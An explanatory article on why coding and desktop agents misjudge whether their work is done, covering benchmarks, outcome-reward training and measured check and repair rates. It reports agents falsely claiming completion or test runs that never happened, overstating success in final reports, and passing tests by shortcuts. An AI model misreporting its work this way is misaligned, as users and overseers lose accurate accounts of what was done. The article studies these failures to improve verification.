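# Training coding and computer-use agents to verify their work before declaring completion

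## What it means for an agent to verify its work

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by running commands, reading the output and editing files. A computer-use agent works on a desktop or in a browser, mostly by clicking and typing. Both decide for themselves when the job is finished, and usually end with a short message to the user. In that message, the agent may report success when the bug is still there or the form never reached the server. Verifying the work means looking for evidence about the result before sending the message, in a place where a mistake would show.

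Agents already run many checks, but a large share of them could not have exposed the mistake that mattered. The usual way of training agents does little to encourage better checks.

### The agent loop, on one small bug

In *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) describe a date-formatting routine with a bug in how it handles locale, the setting that determines which language and regional conventions a program follows. Suppose, for illustration, that a German user asks for a date and gets "5 March 2026" instead of "5. März 2026". Someone files a bug report, and an agent is assigned to fix it.

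The agent works in a loop, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. A program around the model, called the scaffold, sends the model a prompt containing the instructions, a list of available tools and the request. The model responds with either a tool call or a message to the user. If it calls a tool, for example to search for the date routine, the scaffold runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model produces a message with no tool call, which ends the run. Bolin points out that the main product is often the edited code on the user's machine, while the message signals that the loop has ended. The basic loop has no step that compares the message with the code.

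To fix the date bug, the agent might search for the routine, open the file, change four lines so that the routine uses the locale, write a test, run it, see it pass, and finish with "Fixed the locale bug and added a test." The trajectory is the full record, from the bug report to that last message. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) marks the earliest point in the trajectory at which there is a complete solution that a grader could score. The solution at that point is the candidate. In this example, the candidate exists once the agent has changed the four lines, before it writes the test. Anything the agent does afterwards to find out whether those lines are right is a check.

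In Xu and Wu's case the agent's test imports the module and asserts only that the output is a string. In Python it might read:

`assert isinstance(format_date(day, locale="de_DE"), str)`

The test passes. It would also have passed before the fix, because "5 March 2026" is a string too. It does show that the edit has not broken the import or changed the return type, which is worth knowing, but it leaves the locale bug exactly as uncertain as before. A test that could have exposed the bug looks almost the same:

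`assert format_date(day, locale="de_DE") == "5. März 2026"`

This test fails on the old code and passes only if German dates are now correct, so it is a substantive check for this bug. The string test is perfunctory because its result would be the same with or without the bug.

### How graders decide whether the work is right

To measure or train agents, researchers need tasks whose solutions a program can check. For coding, the main source is the history of open-source projects, using a method that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *SWE-bench*. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python repositories and kept the ones that had been merged, resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests before and after applying the rest of the change, and discarded any task in which no test went from failing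 to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

Each task consists of the issue text, a snapshot of the code from before the fix, the developers' accepted solution (the reference fix, or gold fix) and the grading tests. The agent receives only the issue and the snapshot. When it finishes, the grader applies its edits and runs two sets of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the buggy code and pass on the reference fix. Regression tests check behaviour that already worked, and the original benchmark has a median of 51 of them per task. The agent gets credit only if every test passes. For the date bug, the hidden tests might check a German date and a Japanese one. An agent that had repaired only the German case would fail and would not be told why.

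Passing the grading tests does not guarantee that a patch is correct. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found, using newly generated tests, that 29.6% of passing patches behaved differently from the reference fix. Some of those differences may be acceptable, so the share of wrong patches is uncertain. Tests can also reject correct patches. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that an OpenAI model had not solved consistently, all from a 500-task subset that experts had already screened. Engineers found material flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the audited tasks. In one task, the tests import a function by a name that does not appear in the issue, so a correct fix that uses a different name fails on import.

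OpenAI stopped reporting scores on that subset, partly for this reason and partly because models had seen some of the solutions in training. It recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor, then withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. The format is still used because it also produces training tasks. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a pipeline that splits a merged pull request into a fix and its tests, rebuilds the old repository in a container, and accepts the resulting grader only if it fails the buggy code and passes the fixed code.

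Most desktop tasks come with no developer tests, so someone has to write the grader by hand. In *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a configuration file puts a virtual machine into a chosen starting state. The agent sees screenshots and sends mouse and keyboard actions until it issues DONE or FAIL or runs out of steps. A script then retrieves the relevant files, settings or records from the machine. For a task about deleting Amazon's cookies, it fetches the browser's cookies and checks whether any of Amazon's remain. In both OSWorld and *OS-MAP* (2025), a task is complete if the system ends up in the required state, whatever actions the agent took. The screen is only indirect evidence of that state, since a web form can look complete when the server has received nothing.

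Longer tasks need finer grading. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) contains 108 workflows that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, and scores the final state of each against an average of 27 checkpoints. In June 2026, the best agent tested completed 20.6% of the tasks and averaged a partial score of 54.8%. Agents often completed much of a task but left errors in the result. They spent under 7% of their budget on finding and repairing their own errors.

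### Training on the outcome

Reinforcement learning uses the same kind of grader to change the model. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, give a clear account of it. The model makes ten separate attempts at each task. Because the model picks its words partly at random, the attempts differ. Each one earns a reward R of 1 if the final code passes the tests and 0 if it does not, with nothing for any earlier step. This is an outcome reward. Each attempt then gets an advantage, which measures how it did against the others on the same task:

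advantage = (R − average R of the group) / (standard deviation of R in the group + a tiny constant)

Suppose three of the ten attempts at the date bug pass. The average is 0.3 and the standard deviation about 0.46, so each passing attempt has an advantage of about +1.53 and each failing attempt about −0.65. The training step adjusts the model's weights to make the text it wrote in passing attempts more likely and the text it wrote in failing attempts less likely, with a limit on how much a single step can change these probabilities. The model then attempts new tasks, and the process repeats. Golubev and colleagues raised an open model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 11% to 20% by fine-tuning it on its own successful attempts, then to 39% with reinforcement learning.

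One number covers the whole attempt, though. Five invented attempts from that group of ten show the consequence.

| Attempt | Check | Final report | Grading tests | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Asserts the German date, fails; agent repairs the code | Accurate | Pass | +1.53 |
| B | Asserts that the output is a string | "Fixed and tested" | Pass | +1.53 |
| C | None | Claims a test run that never happened | Pass | +1.53 |
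| D | Asserts the German date, fails; agent cannot repair the code | Admits that the bug remains | Fail | −0.65 |
| E | Asserts that the output is a string | "Fixed and tested" | Fail | −0.65 |

Training makes attempt C's false claim more likely along with its correct code. It makes the right test and honest report in attempt D less likely, to the same degree as the string test and false claim in attempt E. *The Verification Horizon* makes the general point that a reward from tests evaluates only the final state of the repository, not how the agent got there.

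Training does reward a good check indirectly. Attempt A passed because its test exposed a mistake that the agent then repaired, and over thousands of tasks such tests should appear more often in passing attempts than in failing ones. The work after a first complete candidate is also valuable, since accuracy rose by an average of 25.4 percentage points between that candidate and the final state across the ten agents that Luo and colleagues examined. But a check is rewarded only if it leads to a successful repair, and the reward doesn't separate the check from everything else in the attempt. Golubev and colleagues themselves call the resulting updates noisy and inefficient.

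Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* that if all the attempts at a task pass, or all fail, every advantage is zero, so there is no training signal however much the attempts differ in their debugging and checking. In Golubev and colleagues' setup, a test run that finds no error can even lower the reward, because every step beyond a threshold adds a penalty. The penalty grows to a full point at the step limit, so a fix that passes on the last permitted step earns nothing. Some researchers therefore add a separate reward for the checks.

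When the reward depends only on whether the code passes, an accurate final report is not rewarded even indirectly, because a sentence written after the last edit cannot change the result. In Golubev and colleagues' set-up, the command that ends an attempt takes no arguments, so the agent submits no report to grade. They observe that their reward encourages the agent to submit a patch "at any cost" and to act confidently when a solution is unlikely. OSWorld makes a narrow exception by giving credit to an agent that declares FAIL on an impossible task.

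Things may be worse where a grader does read the report. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) raises the possibility that graders rate a report that discloses partial work below one that claims completion, in which case training would penalise disclosure. The paper did not test whether this pressure causes overclaiming, but it notes that OpenAI blamed graders that had rewarded successful-looking attempts for its o3 model's false claims about its own actions.

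### Running, detecting, reading and reporting

Verification has four parts that can fail separately: the agent must run a check, the check must be able to detect an error in the work, and the agent must read the result correctly and report it accurately.

Terminal agents, which work through a command line, almost always check their work. Luo and colleagues found that their ten agents ran a check after 99.53% of complete candidates. All ten used the same scaffold, and the desktop agents in OSWorld 2.0 did skip verification, so the figure may not apply in other settings. Rewarding agents like these ten for running more tests would target a rare failure.

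Much of the difficulty is in detecting errors. The same agents' checks exposed only 61.43% of the wrong candidates. Xu and Wu replayed agents' checks on the original buggy code and found that 46.0% of the comparable passing checks gave no information about the bug. How well a check works depends on the particular failure. The string test, for example, would catch a routine that returned nothing, while the German test would miss a fault in Japanese dates.

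An agent can read too much into a sound check. In the example, the string test shows only that the routine returns a string, but the agent concludes that the locale bug is gone. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) lists 56 claims in which an agent inferred a further result from a finished step or a limited check. In Luo and colleagues' study, the candidate was wrong 92.65% of the time when checks found an error, but correct only 51.52% of the time when they found none. An agent should therefore trust its failing checks much more than its passing ones.

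An agent can do all of that correctly and still misreport the result. In one case from the same paper, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed its branch and reported "Done". It had pushed the branch to the main repository, while the pull request it was supposed to update tracked a branch in a contributor's fork. The tests had passed, but they checked only the code, and the agent's report also implied that the pull request had been updated. A false completion is a report of success on a task that the agent has not done. Various forms of overstated success made up 69.3% of the unfaithful claims in that paper.

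When agents misreport their work, they seem to err toward claiming completion. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, all nine final reports that contradicted the record claimed completion. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for the output of a program file that differed from every version it had run. Another 21 reports admitted partial completion or failure, and none of them contradicted the record.

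## When checking is easier than doing

Training an agent to check its work is worthwhile only if its checks can separate right results from wrong ones. One reason to expect that they can is that recognising a solution is often easier than finding one. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, calls this the asymmetry of verification. A Sudoku takes many trials to solve, but a filled grid is trivial to check. However, checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it.

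### The generation–verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this intuition into a quantity. Let f be the model that produces answers and J(f) its average score, which is its accuracy when every answer is either right or wrong. A model g, which may be the same model, scores each answer. A rule w turns those scores into weights, for instance 1 for the answers that g accepts and 0 for the rest. The generation–verification gap is the accuracy after this reweighting minus the accuracy before it:

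gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

Here û_g is the score g assigns as a stand-in for the true score, and f[w(û_g)] is the mix of answers that remains after weighting.

Suppose a model gets half its answers right, and on review accepts 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers it accepts 45 right and 30 wrong, so 60% of the accepted answers are right, a gap of 10 points over the original 50%. If it also accepted 90% of the wrong ones, half the accepted answers would be right and the gap would be zero. The string test for the date routine likewise accepts wrong answers as often as right ones.

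Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each prompt by the largest improvement possible. Going from 50% to 60% closes a fifth of the distance to a perfect score. A model already at 99% can gain only one percentage point, and its remaining errors are probably subtle. Both the gap and the relative gap measure how much information checking adds beyond what the first answer already reflected. Neither predicts an agent's final performance, because agents usually repair a rejected candidate instead of drawing a fresh one.

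Early measurements, on base models from 2024 and before, showed that models can fail to check a task even when it is easy to check in theory. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of small Sudoku puzzles and gained 17 points by selecting among its own answers, while smaller models in its family gained almost nothing. On trivia questions, the gain stayed below one point at every model size. With the same checker, the gain was smaller when a stronger model wrote the answers, because its errors were harder to spot.

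Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine benchmarks of logic, mathematics and knowledge, none of them agentic coding. They measured verifier gain, which is closely related to the gap: the share of accepted answers that are right, minus the solver's accuracy. Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when a model from another family checked them. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models gained almost nothing from a separate round of self-checking. They had already checked their work while solving in 96% and 73% of their outputs, respectively, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Coding agents also run checks on nearly every candidate solution, so one more review by the same agent may add little.

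### Coverage and selection

When a system makes several attempts at each task, its final accuracy is its coverage multiplied by its selection efficiency. Coverage is the share of tasks for which at least one attempt is correct. Selection efficiency is the share of those tasks for which the system returns a correct attempt.

selected accuracy = coverage × selection efficiency

With 60% coverage and 80% efficiency, the system gets 48% of tasks right. On another 12%, it generates a correct solution but returns a wrong one, and on the remaining 40%, it never generates a correct solution. Perfect selection would therefore raise the success rate only to 60%.

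*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports these numbers for an open 30-billion-parameter coding model that made eight attempts at each of 270 SWE-bench Verified issues. Before further training, coverage was 46.7% and efficiency 0.72, so the attempts the model selected solved 33.5% of the issues. Picking attempts at random would have solved 26.0%. The model's checks thus gained 7.5 of the 20.7 points available from better selection.

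They conclude that selection limits performance more than generation does, but their counts make this uncertain. On the full set of 500 issues, a single attempt solved 189. Eight runs, each with different working instructions, solved 305 between them. Perfect selection could have solved 116 more issues than the single attempt, but the remaining 195 had no correct patch in any of the eight runs. Checks can help with those only indirectly, because a failed test can send the agent to another part of the code, where it may find a fix it would have missed.

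*Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, 2026) distinguishes two causes of poor selection: tests that don't separate right programs from wrong ones, and a selection rule that misuses good test results. When models wrote their own tests, weak tests were the main limit on BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks. On LiveCodeBench, which consists of competition problems, the models also failed to produce correct programs even after many attempts.

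### When author and checker share a mistake

Suppose the agent repairing the German date routine believes that Germans write "5 März 2026", without the full stop. It changes the code to print that and writes a test that expects it. The test fails on the old code and passes on the new code, but the date is still wrong. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) calls this a common-mode failure, in which code and tests based on the same interpretation are wrong on the same inputs.

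Errors of this kind make a checker more likely to accept wrong answers. If the model in the earlier example accepted 80% of its wrong answers instead of 60%, its gap would fall from 10 points to about 3. Lu and colleagues found across model families that the more a checker's own solutions resembled the solver's, the more wrong answers it accepted and the less it gained.

*Verification Trap* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect by inserting one misleading sentence into programming problems, for example one implying that a list was sorted, while leaving the hidden tests unchanged. A model wrote 64 programs for each problem, and tests written from the same misleading prompt determined which program to return. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on HumanEval+, a set of short Python problems, coverage fell from 90.5% to 84.0% and selection efficiency from 0.95 to 0.86. The share of problems for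 which the returned program was correct fell from 85.8% to 72.0%.

Efficiency fell in all eleven combinations of model and benchmark in the paper's table. The tests were part of the reason. The share of the 32B model's tests with an input that contradicted the false sentence fell by 18.9 percentage points. In one problem, the selected program assumed that every number after the first even one was also even, and the model had written no test that mixed the order of odd and even numbers.

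Selection still improved on the first sample, and in ten of the eleven combinations the gain was larger with the false sentence than without it, presumably because there were more errors to catch. The tests caught some ordinary mistakes but often missed the planted one. In the main comparison, adding more tests from the same checker raised accuracy by only 1.0 point, whereas an auditor that ignored the false premise raised it by 4.7 points. The models were small and old by late-2026 standards, and real misreadings seldom come from a planted sentence, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to current agents.

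A separate checker can still pick up the author's misreading if it reads the author's code, explanation or tests. Giving the checker a fresh context may not be enough either. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing where each answer came from. They accepted their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models, even after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how easy each error was to miss. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that using a different model doesn't guarantee independence, because models may share training data or common interpretations. It also treats an assertion finalized before the patch existed as different evidence from one the agent revised after seeing what the patch does.

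A checker that has to solve the whole problem again can make a new series of errors. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), which describes a system of cooperating agents, instead gives the checker one claim, the evidence for it and the requirement the claim has to meet. Refuting one claim takes less open-ended work than producing the full result, so this restores some of the advantage that checking has over doing.

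### Where checks add information

Checking is much easier than doing when a short action settles a specific question. Running a program shows what it does with a given input, even if the program took days to write. A database query shows whether a record exists, even if creating it took many clicks. The answer comes from the program or the database rather than the agent's opinion of its own work, though the agent still has to ask the right question.

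Good tests written in advance widen the gap further. Wei compares them to an answer key because someone does the hard work once, and every later solution is then quick to check. Galanti and colleagues used part of the BigCodeBench tests to select among eight attempts by a 7-billion-parameter model. It scored 62.7% on the remaining tests, compared with 56.6% for a single attempt by a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family.

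The benefit is smaller when agents already invent useful checks. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) tested agents on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles. Some agents had a tool that replayed their model of a puzzle against everything they had observed and listed the mismatches. These agents ranked first in all four settings but also used the most tokens in each. In one setting their lead was small, with a score of 74.8 against 72.5 and 73.1 for agents without the tool.

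The timing of checks also matters. In a preliminary study for *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), a coding agent that compared and scored alternative actions only in its closing steps resolved 76.6% of issues. It made these comparisons at 4% of its steps, at 1.29 times the usual cost. Making them at fixed intervals did not bring the same benefit.

Checking from memory is much weaker. A model that does not know a fact usually cannot confirm it either, which explains the tiny gap on trivia. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) did find a gap for facts that models had only partly learned, because recognition developed before recall. But after being trained on a changed fact, the models gave the new answer and still confirmed the old one as correct. An agent that reviews a library call from memory might likewise approve a form the library no longer supports, whereas running the call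 would expose the error.

### Has checking become the harder part?

*The Verification Horizon* argues that checking a coding agent's work, once easier than producing it, is becoming harder. Stronger models and better scaffolds can easily produce elaborate candidate solutions. But every test, rubric or judge only approximates what the user wants, and users often cannot state that fully until they see a result they dislike. Training then pushes the model towards whatever the approximation rewards, so the difference between what is rewarded and what the user wants grows. The Qwen team concludes that no fixed checker will stay adequate and that checkers must improve along with the agents.

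The claim that generation is easy holds for plausible solutions, but not yet for correct ones. The best agent on OSWorld 2.0 completed only a fifth of the benchmark's long desktop tasks in June 2026, and the eight runs by the 30-billion-parameter model left 195 of 500 issues unsolved. Wei compares checking with finding a correct solution, whereas in the Qwen argument the comparison is with producing a plausible one, which will often make checking seem harder.

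The point about unstated intent is stronger. The Qwen team built a judge that could explore a repository and run commands, and compared its verdicts on training tasks with human labels. Its F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) was 91–95% for recognising unclear instructions, but only 75–81% for deciding whether the tests matched the instruction. Some instructions depended on private Slack discussions, and some tests required a typographical error in the output. An agent cannot discover such requirements by testing its own code.

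In visual work, a useful judge may still be a poor basis for declaring a task finished. The team's judges scored web pages from screenshots and source code. Their ranking of eight models correlated with the human ranking at 0.81 to 0.91, but they agreed with people on only 34–41% of head-to-head comparisons. Averaging over hundreds of pages hides errors that matter when an agent is deciding about one page. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues that judging is easier than producing even in creative work, because the author must search for something both good and new. It also acknowledges that using an approximate judge to select outputs raises their expected quality but doesn't guarantee a correct one.

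For long projects, the Qwen team had an evaluator compare up to four complete codebases written from the same specification. It picked the one that scored best on the original developers' tests 57.9% to 67.4% of the time, depending on its instructions, while a random pick from four would succeed 25% of the time. The evaluator therefore did better than chance, but even with the best instructions it was wrong about a third of the time. Early versions often read the code without running it, or tested single functions and missed that the whole project would not start. Instructions to test the project end to end helped, but a very long list of rules made the evaluator worse.

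These cases are hard for different reasons, and *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* argues against treating "hard to verify" as a single category. A long project may have a definite answer that takes a lot of work to obtain. The developers' tests supplied one, but someone had to write them first. A wish that the user has not expressed has no definite answer until the user gives one. The worry about training pressure concerns what happens to a check once it becomes a reward, as when the Qwen team saw agents pass tests by taking shortcuts. Checking is therefore harder than doing for intent, appearance and large specifications, but not for narrow questions about what a program does, which an agent can still answer with little effort by running it.

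### Reviewing, retrying and testing on 500 issues

Mohsin and colleagues compared several ways of spending extra work on all 500 SWE-bench Verified issues, using the same model and scaffold throughout.

| Procedure | Issues solved | Attempts per issue | Total agent steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated self-verification | 184 (36.8%) | 3.99 | 189,371 |
| Single attempt | 189 (37.8%) | 1.00 | 41,332 |
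| Blind retry | 213 (42.6%) | not reported | 139,632 |
| Eight samples | 234 (46.8%) | 8.00 | 275,943 |
| Differential verification | 264 (52.8%) | 3.12 | 132,697 |

In the self-verification runs, the agent submitted a patch and then audited it up to three times. It was instructed to assume the patch was wrong and look for a concrete reason, yet 78 to 85% of the audits changed no code. An audit should leave a correct patch alone, but only 36.8% of the issues ended up solved. If the audits were spread evenly over the issues, more than half of the audits that changed nothing left a wrong patch in place. The audit prompt also included an instruction to run the issue's fail-to-pass tests, although the paper says the audits had no feedback from the grader.

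Attempt limits and stopping rules differed, so the table does not compare the procedures using the same number of steps. But too few steps cannot explain self-verification's poor result, since it used about 50,000 more steps than blind retry and solved 29 fewer issues. It also solved five fewer issues than a single attempt, but that difference is too small to show that auditing did harm.

Differential verification ran the agent's own reproduction of the bug with and without the patch, and used the results to decide whether to stop or to search elsewhere. It solved 30 more issues than eight samples did, with less than half the steps, though fewer steps may not mean fewer tokens or less running time. The team developed its methods on this benchmark, so the advantage may be smaller elsewhere. The advantage seems to have come from the run on the unpatched code. In an ablation (a rerun with one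 component removed) that left out this run, the same search solved 47.4% of the issues, close to the result for eight samples.

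## Measuring how well an agent checks

An agent may catch most of its errors but fail to repair them, or it may catch few but repair those it does. These weaknesses need different training, and the agent's final score does not distinguish between them. Luo and colleagues developed a way to measure error detection and repair separately using recorded runs, and these measurements can serve as a baseline before training starts.

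### From recorded runs to rates

Ten models each attempted the 89 tasks in TerminalBench 2.1 three times. These are command-line tasks, each with its own grader. In one, the agent must complete a proof that n + m = m + n in the proof assistant Coq and then compile it.

The procedure starts by finding the first complete candidate, which in this task is the first proof the agent writes with no gaps, whether or not it is right. A language model judge reads the trajectory and identifies the exact tool call that completed it, because an agent often writes a file and tests it within a single turn.

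The judge then classifies the checks the agent ran on that candidate, up to the first repair, by whether they exposed an error, exposed none, or gave no usable result, for instance because a test timed out. Here the agent compiled its proof and the compiler rejected it, which counts as an exposed error. The judge does not have access to the task's grade, so the grade cannot influence the classification.

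To find out whether the candidate was right, Luo and colleagues start a fresh copy of the environment, replay the agent's commands up to that point and run the official grader. Here the proof fails, but in the original run the agent then corrected one step, recompiled the proof and passed the final grading. They therefore record a wrong candidate, an exposed error and a right final result for this run. They obtained 2,498 valid replays this way and computed each rate per model before averaging.

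| Rate | Definition | Mean | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiation | Share of complete candidates that the agent went on to check | 99.5% | 98.1–100% |
| Error detection | Share of wrong candidates whose checks exposed an error | 61.4% | 48.9–71.5% |
| Precision of error signals | Share of candidates with an exposed error that were wrong | 92.7% | 85.5–98.7% |
| Acceptance of correct work | Share of right candidates whose checks exposed no error | 90.3% | 86.8–93.1% |
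| Reliability of a pass | Share of candidates with a pass (no exposed error) that were right | 51.5% | 29.8–67.3% |
| Repair success | Share of wrong candidates with an exposed error that ended as a right result | 49.4% | 23.7–75.7% |

A test of how well an agent checks should measure both how often it catches wrong code and how often it accepts correct code, since an agent that rejected everything would catch every error. In *SpecGuardBench* (2026), four coding agents wrote checks from a written specification for each of 291 tasks. The share of tasks on which GPT-5.6 Sol caught the faulty program was eight percentage points higher than GLM-5.3's, but the share on which it rejected a correct program was also eight points higher. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) found a similar trade-off when ten models reviewed finished code, half of it wrong. Seven lenient models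 accepted 77–95% of the wrong code, and the three strict ones rejected 41–58% of the correct code.

A weaker agent can have a higher detection rate than a stronger one. Checks by Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest of the ten models, exposed 69.8% of its wrong candidates, compared with 49.6% for GPT-5.5. Only 12% of Qwen3.5-9B's first candidates were right, and many of its errors were presumably crude ones that any run of the program would reveal. A training team should therefore compare detection before and after training on the same set of candidates. Otherwise, a model that has learned to avoid easy errors will seem to have become worse at checking.

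Repair varies much more between models. Qwen3.5-9B repaired 23.7% of its exposed errors, while GPT-5.5 repaired 75.5%. Across the ten models, repair success correlates with final accuracy at 0.98. This doesn't show how much training on repair alone would improve accuracy, because each successful repair itself adds to final accuracy, and a model that writes better code will usually repair better too.

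Agents sometimes fail to repair an error because they don't act on what they have seen. *Failure as a Process* (2026) found that visible error signals appeared at similar rates in successful and failed runs of command-line agents. But 92% of the successful runs responded to at least one such signal before recovery became impossible, compared with 37% of the failed ones.

### Judges, scaffold and the first round of checks

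A grader determines whether each candidate is correct, but the other entries depend on majority votes by three judge models, which labelled every trajectory. All three judges agreed exactly on where the first candidate appeared in 74% of cases, and on what the checks showed in 85%. The judges were 77–87% accurate against human-reviewed labels, but that comparison covered only 20 trajectories. One judge, GLM-5.2, was also one of the ten agents. Differences of a few points between agents may therefore be labelling error, though only a large amount of error could explain the gap between 99.5% initiation and 61.4% detection.

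A team repeating the procedure should have people label more runs. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also used three model judges on coding trajectories, but a human labelled 180 stages without seeing the judges' answers. Agreement on what the agent had done ranged from 89% to 97%, depending on the label.

The labelling rules also affect the result. An error counts as exposed if it is visible in the output, even if the agent overlooks it, so the detection rate is higher than the rate at which agents notice their errors. A successful check counts as a pass even if it is narrow, so the string test for the date routine would count.

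The detection rate covers only an agent's first checks of a candidate, because the judge stops at the first repair. The agent can still correct some of the errors those checks miss. Out of 100 tasks, about 49 of GPT-5.5's first candidates were right and 51 were wrong. Its first checks exposed an error in 25 of the wrong ones, and it repaired 19 of those, which would bring it to 68 right results. It finished with 79, so it seems to have corrected about ten more candidates after its first checks had shown nothing wrong.

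All ten agents ran in Terminus-2, a plain scaffold that gives the model a terminal and prompts it for an analysis, a plan and commands at each turn. Its basic prompt contains no instruction to test the work, so the near-universal checking was not simply compliance with the prompt. Checking was also common in Cuadron and Gupta's runs, which used a different scaffold and in which agents called a test runner before 97% of 55,487 submissions.

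Missed errors are common in other scaffolds too. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reports a manual review of 45 terminal tasks that Kimi K3 had failed in the openJiuwen scaffold. In 35 of them, the agent had certified its own work as complete. In three others, it had seen a discrepancy and blamed something outside the work, such as a defect in its own test. The rates probably depend on the scaffold, so a team should measure its agent in the scaffold it intends to use.

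### What a pass is worth

Passes in the ten-agent study were unreliable largely because most of the first candidates were wrong to begin with. Let p be the share of candidates that are right before any check, a the acceptance rate and d the detection rate. If every check gives a usable result, Bayes' theorem gives the reliability of a pass:

P(right | pass) = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·(1 − d))

At the average rates, a = 0.90 and d = 0.61, the checks pass 90% of correct candidates and miss 39% of wrong ones. If 30 of 100 candidates are correct, the checks pass 27 of them and about 27 of the 70 wrong ones, so about half of the candidates that pass are correct. If 70 of 100 are correct, the same checks pass 63 correct candidates and about 12 wrong ones, so about 84% of those that pass are correct.

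In both cases, a pass multiplies the odds that the work is right by a/(1 − d), or about 2.3. That ratio measures how good the check is, while the 50% and the 85% also depend on how often the work was right to begin with. The formula predicts that 64% of GPT-5.5's passes and 30% of Qwen3.5-9B's are right, which matches the measured values. Qwen3.5-9B's passes were unreliable because it wrote so many wrong candidates. If its candidates had been right as often as GPT-5.5's, and its checks had stayed as accurate, its passes would have been right 75% of the time.

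The same calculation shows that, at the present acceptance rate, detection would have to rise to about 77% when 70% of candidates are right, and to about 96% when 30% are, for a pass to be right 90% of the time. Error signals become less reliable as more candidates are right. They are correct 94% of the time when 30% of candidates are right, but only 73% of the time when 70% are. As an agent gets better at writing code, it should therefore examine a failing check more carefully before changing the code.

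A passing self-test can be much less reliable at one stage of a project than at another. Wang and colleagues had ten coding agents build features in two to ten stages, each building on the agent's own earlier code, and never told them whether a stage had passed the hidden tests. Among later stages that ended with a passing self-test, 71% were correct if the previous stage had passed the hidden tests, but only 24.5% were correct if it had failed. The agents did not notice the earlier failure in 95% of cases, so they had no reason to trust the later self-test less.

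Reliability can also be high almost entirely because most candidates are good. Cuadron and Gupta gave agents chains of 20 requests on 140 Python projects and ran hidden tests after each request. Submissions that followed a passing test run failed the hidden tests for their request 8.3% of the time, so about 92% of those passes were right. But all submissions together failed only 8.6% of the time, so a pass raised the chance of being right by just 0.3 percentage points. In the ten-agent study, a pass raised it from about 32% to 52%.

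In Wang and colleagues' study, a passing self-test at the end of a stage was also weak evidence that the work was right. Of the stages that ended on a pass, 52.7% were right, against 50.4% of all stages. Both of these studies looked at tests near the end of the work, while Luo and colleagues looked at the first checks on the first candidate. That probably explains much of the difference, because by the time an agent stops, it has usually fixed the errors its tests could expose, and the remaining errors are mostly ones the tests can't detect. A baseline that records only the last test run can make checking look useless even if earlier checks did a lot of good, so it should also include the first candidate.

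### When to stop

Passing a test is a better reason to stop on a task the agent usually gets right than on one it usually gets wrong. The effect of stopping early also depends on whether the agent would have repaired the work, left it alone or broken it in the remaining time.

Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, measured how well agents check their work by replaying about 6,000 coding runs by eight open models and grading the patch at intermediate points. The hidden tests failed in about 30% of the runs in which the agent's own tests had passed. After its first pass, Qwen3.6-27B ran another 18 commands on average, which accounted for 42% of the cost of those runs in the mini-SWE-agent scaffold. In 80–87% of those runs, it then submitted the patch it already had.

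Stopping at the first pass would have saved 24–31% of the cost, but in some sets of runs it would have lowered the share of issues solved by up to 3.9 percentage points. Another rule is to stop once the tests have passed twice on the same patch. On 386 new runs, this saved 23% of the cost and lowered the share solved by 1.0 point, though the result does not rule out a loss of more than 2 points. The second pass may come from rerunning the same test, which gives no new information about the patch. The rule probably works because two passes with no edit in between show that the agent has finished changing the code.

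The same rule would have lowered Qwen3.6-27B's solve rate by 2.8 points in another scaffold, SWE-agent, compared with 0.3 points over all its runs in mini-SWE-agent. The model changed its patch after the stopping point in 40% of the runs the rule would have stopped in SWE-agent, compared with 10% in mini-SWE-agent, and the average change helped about as much in both. DeepSeek-V4-Flash broke more patches than it repaired after a pass, so stopping it at the first pass would have raised its solve rate by 1.7 points. *Termination Lag* (2026) also found that later edits sometimes break a correct fix. In its core settings, a median of 35–60% of the steps in a solved run came after the first correct patch.

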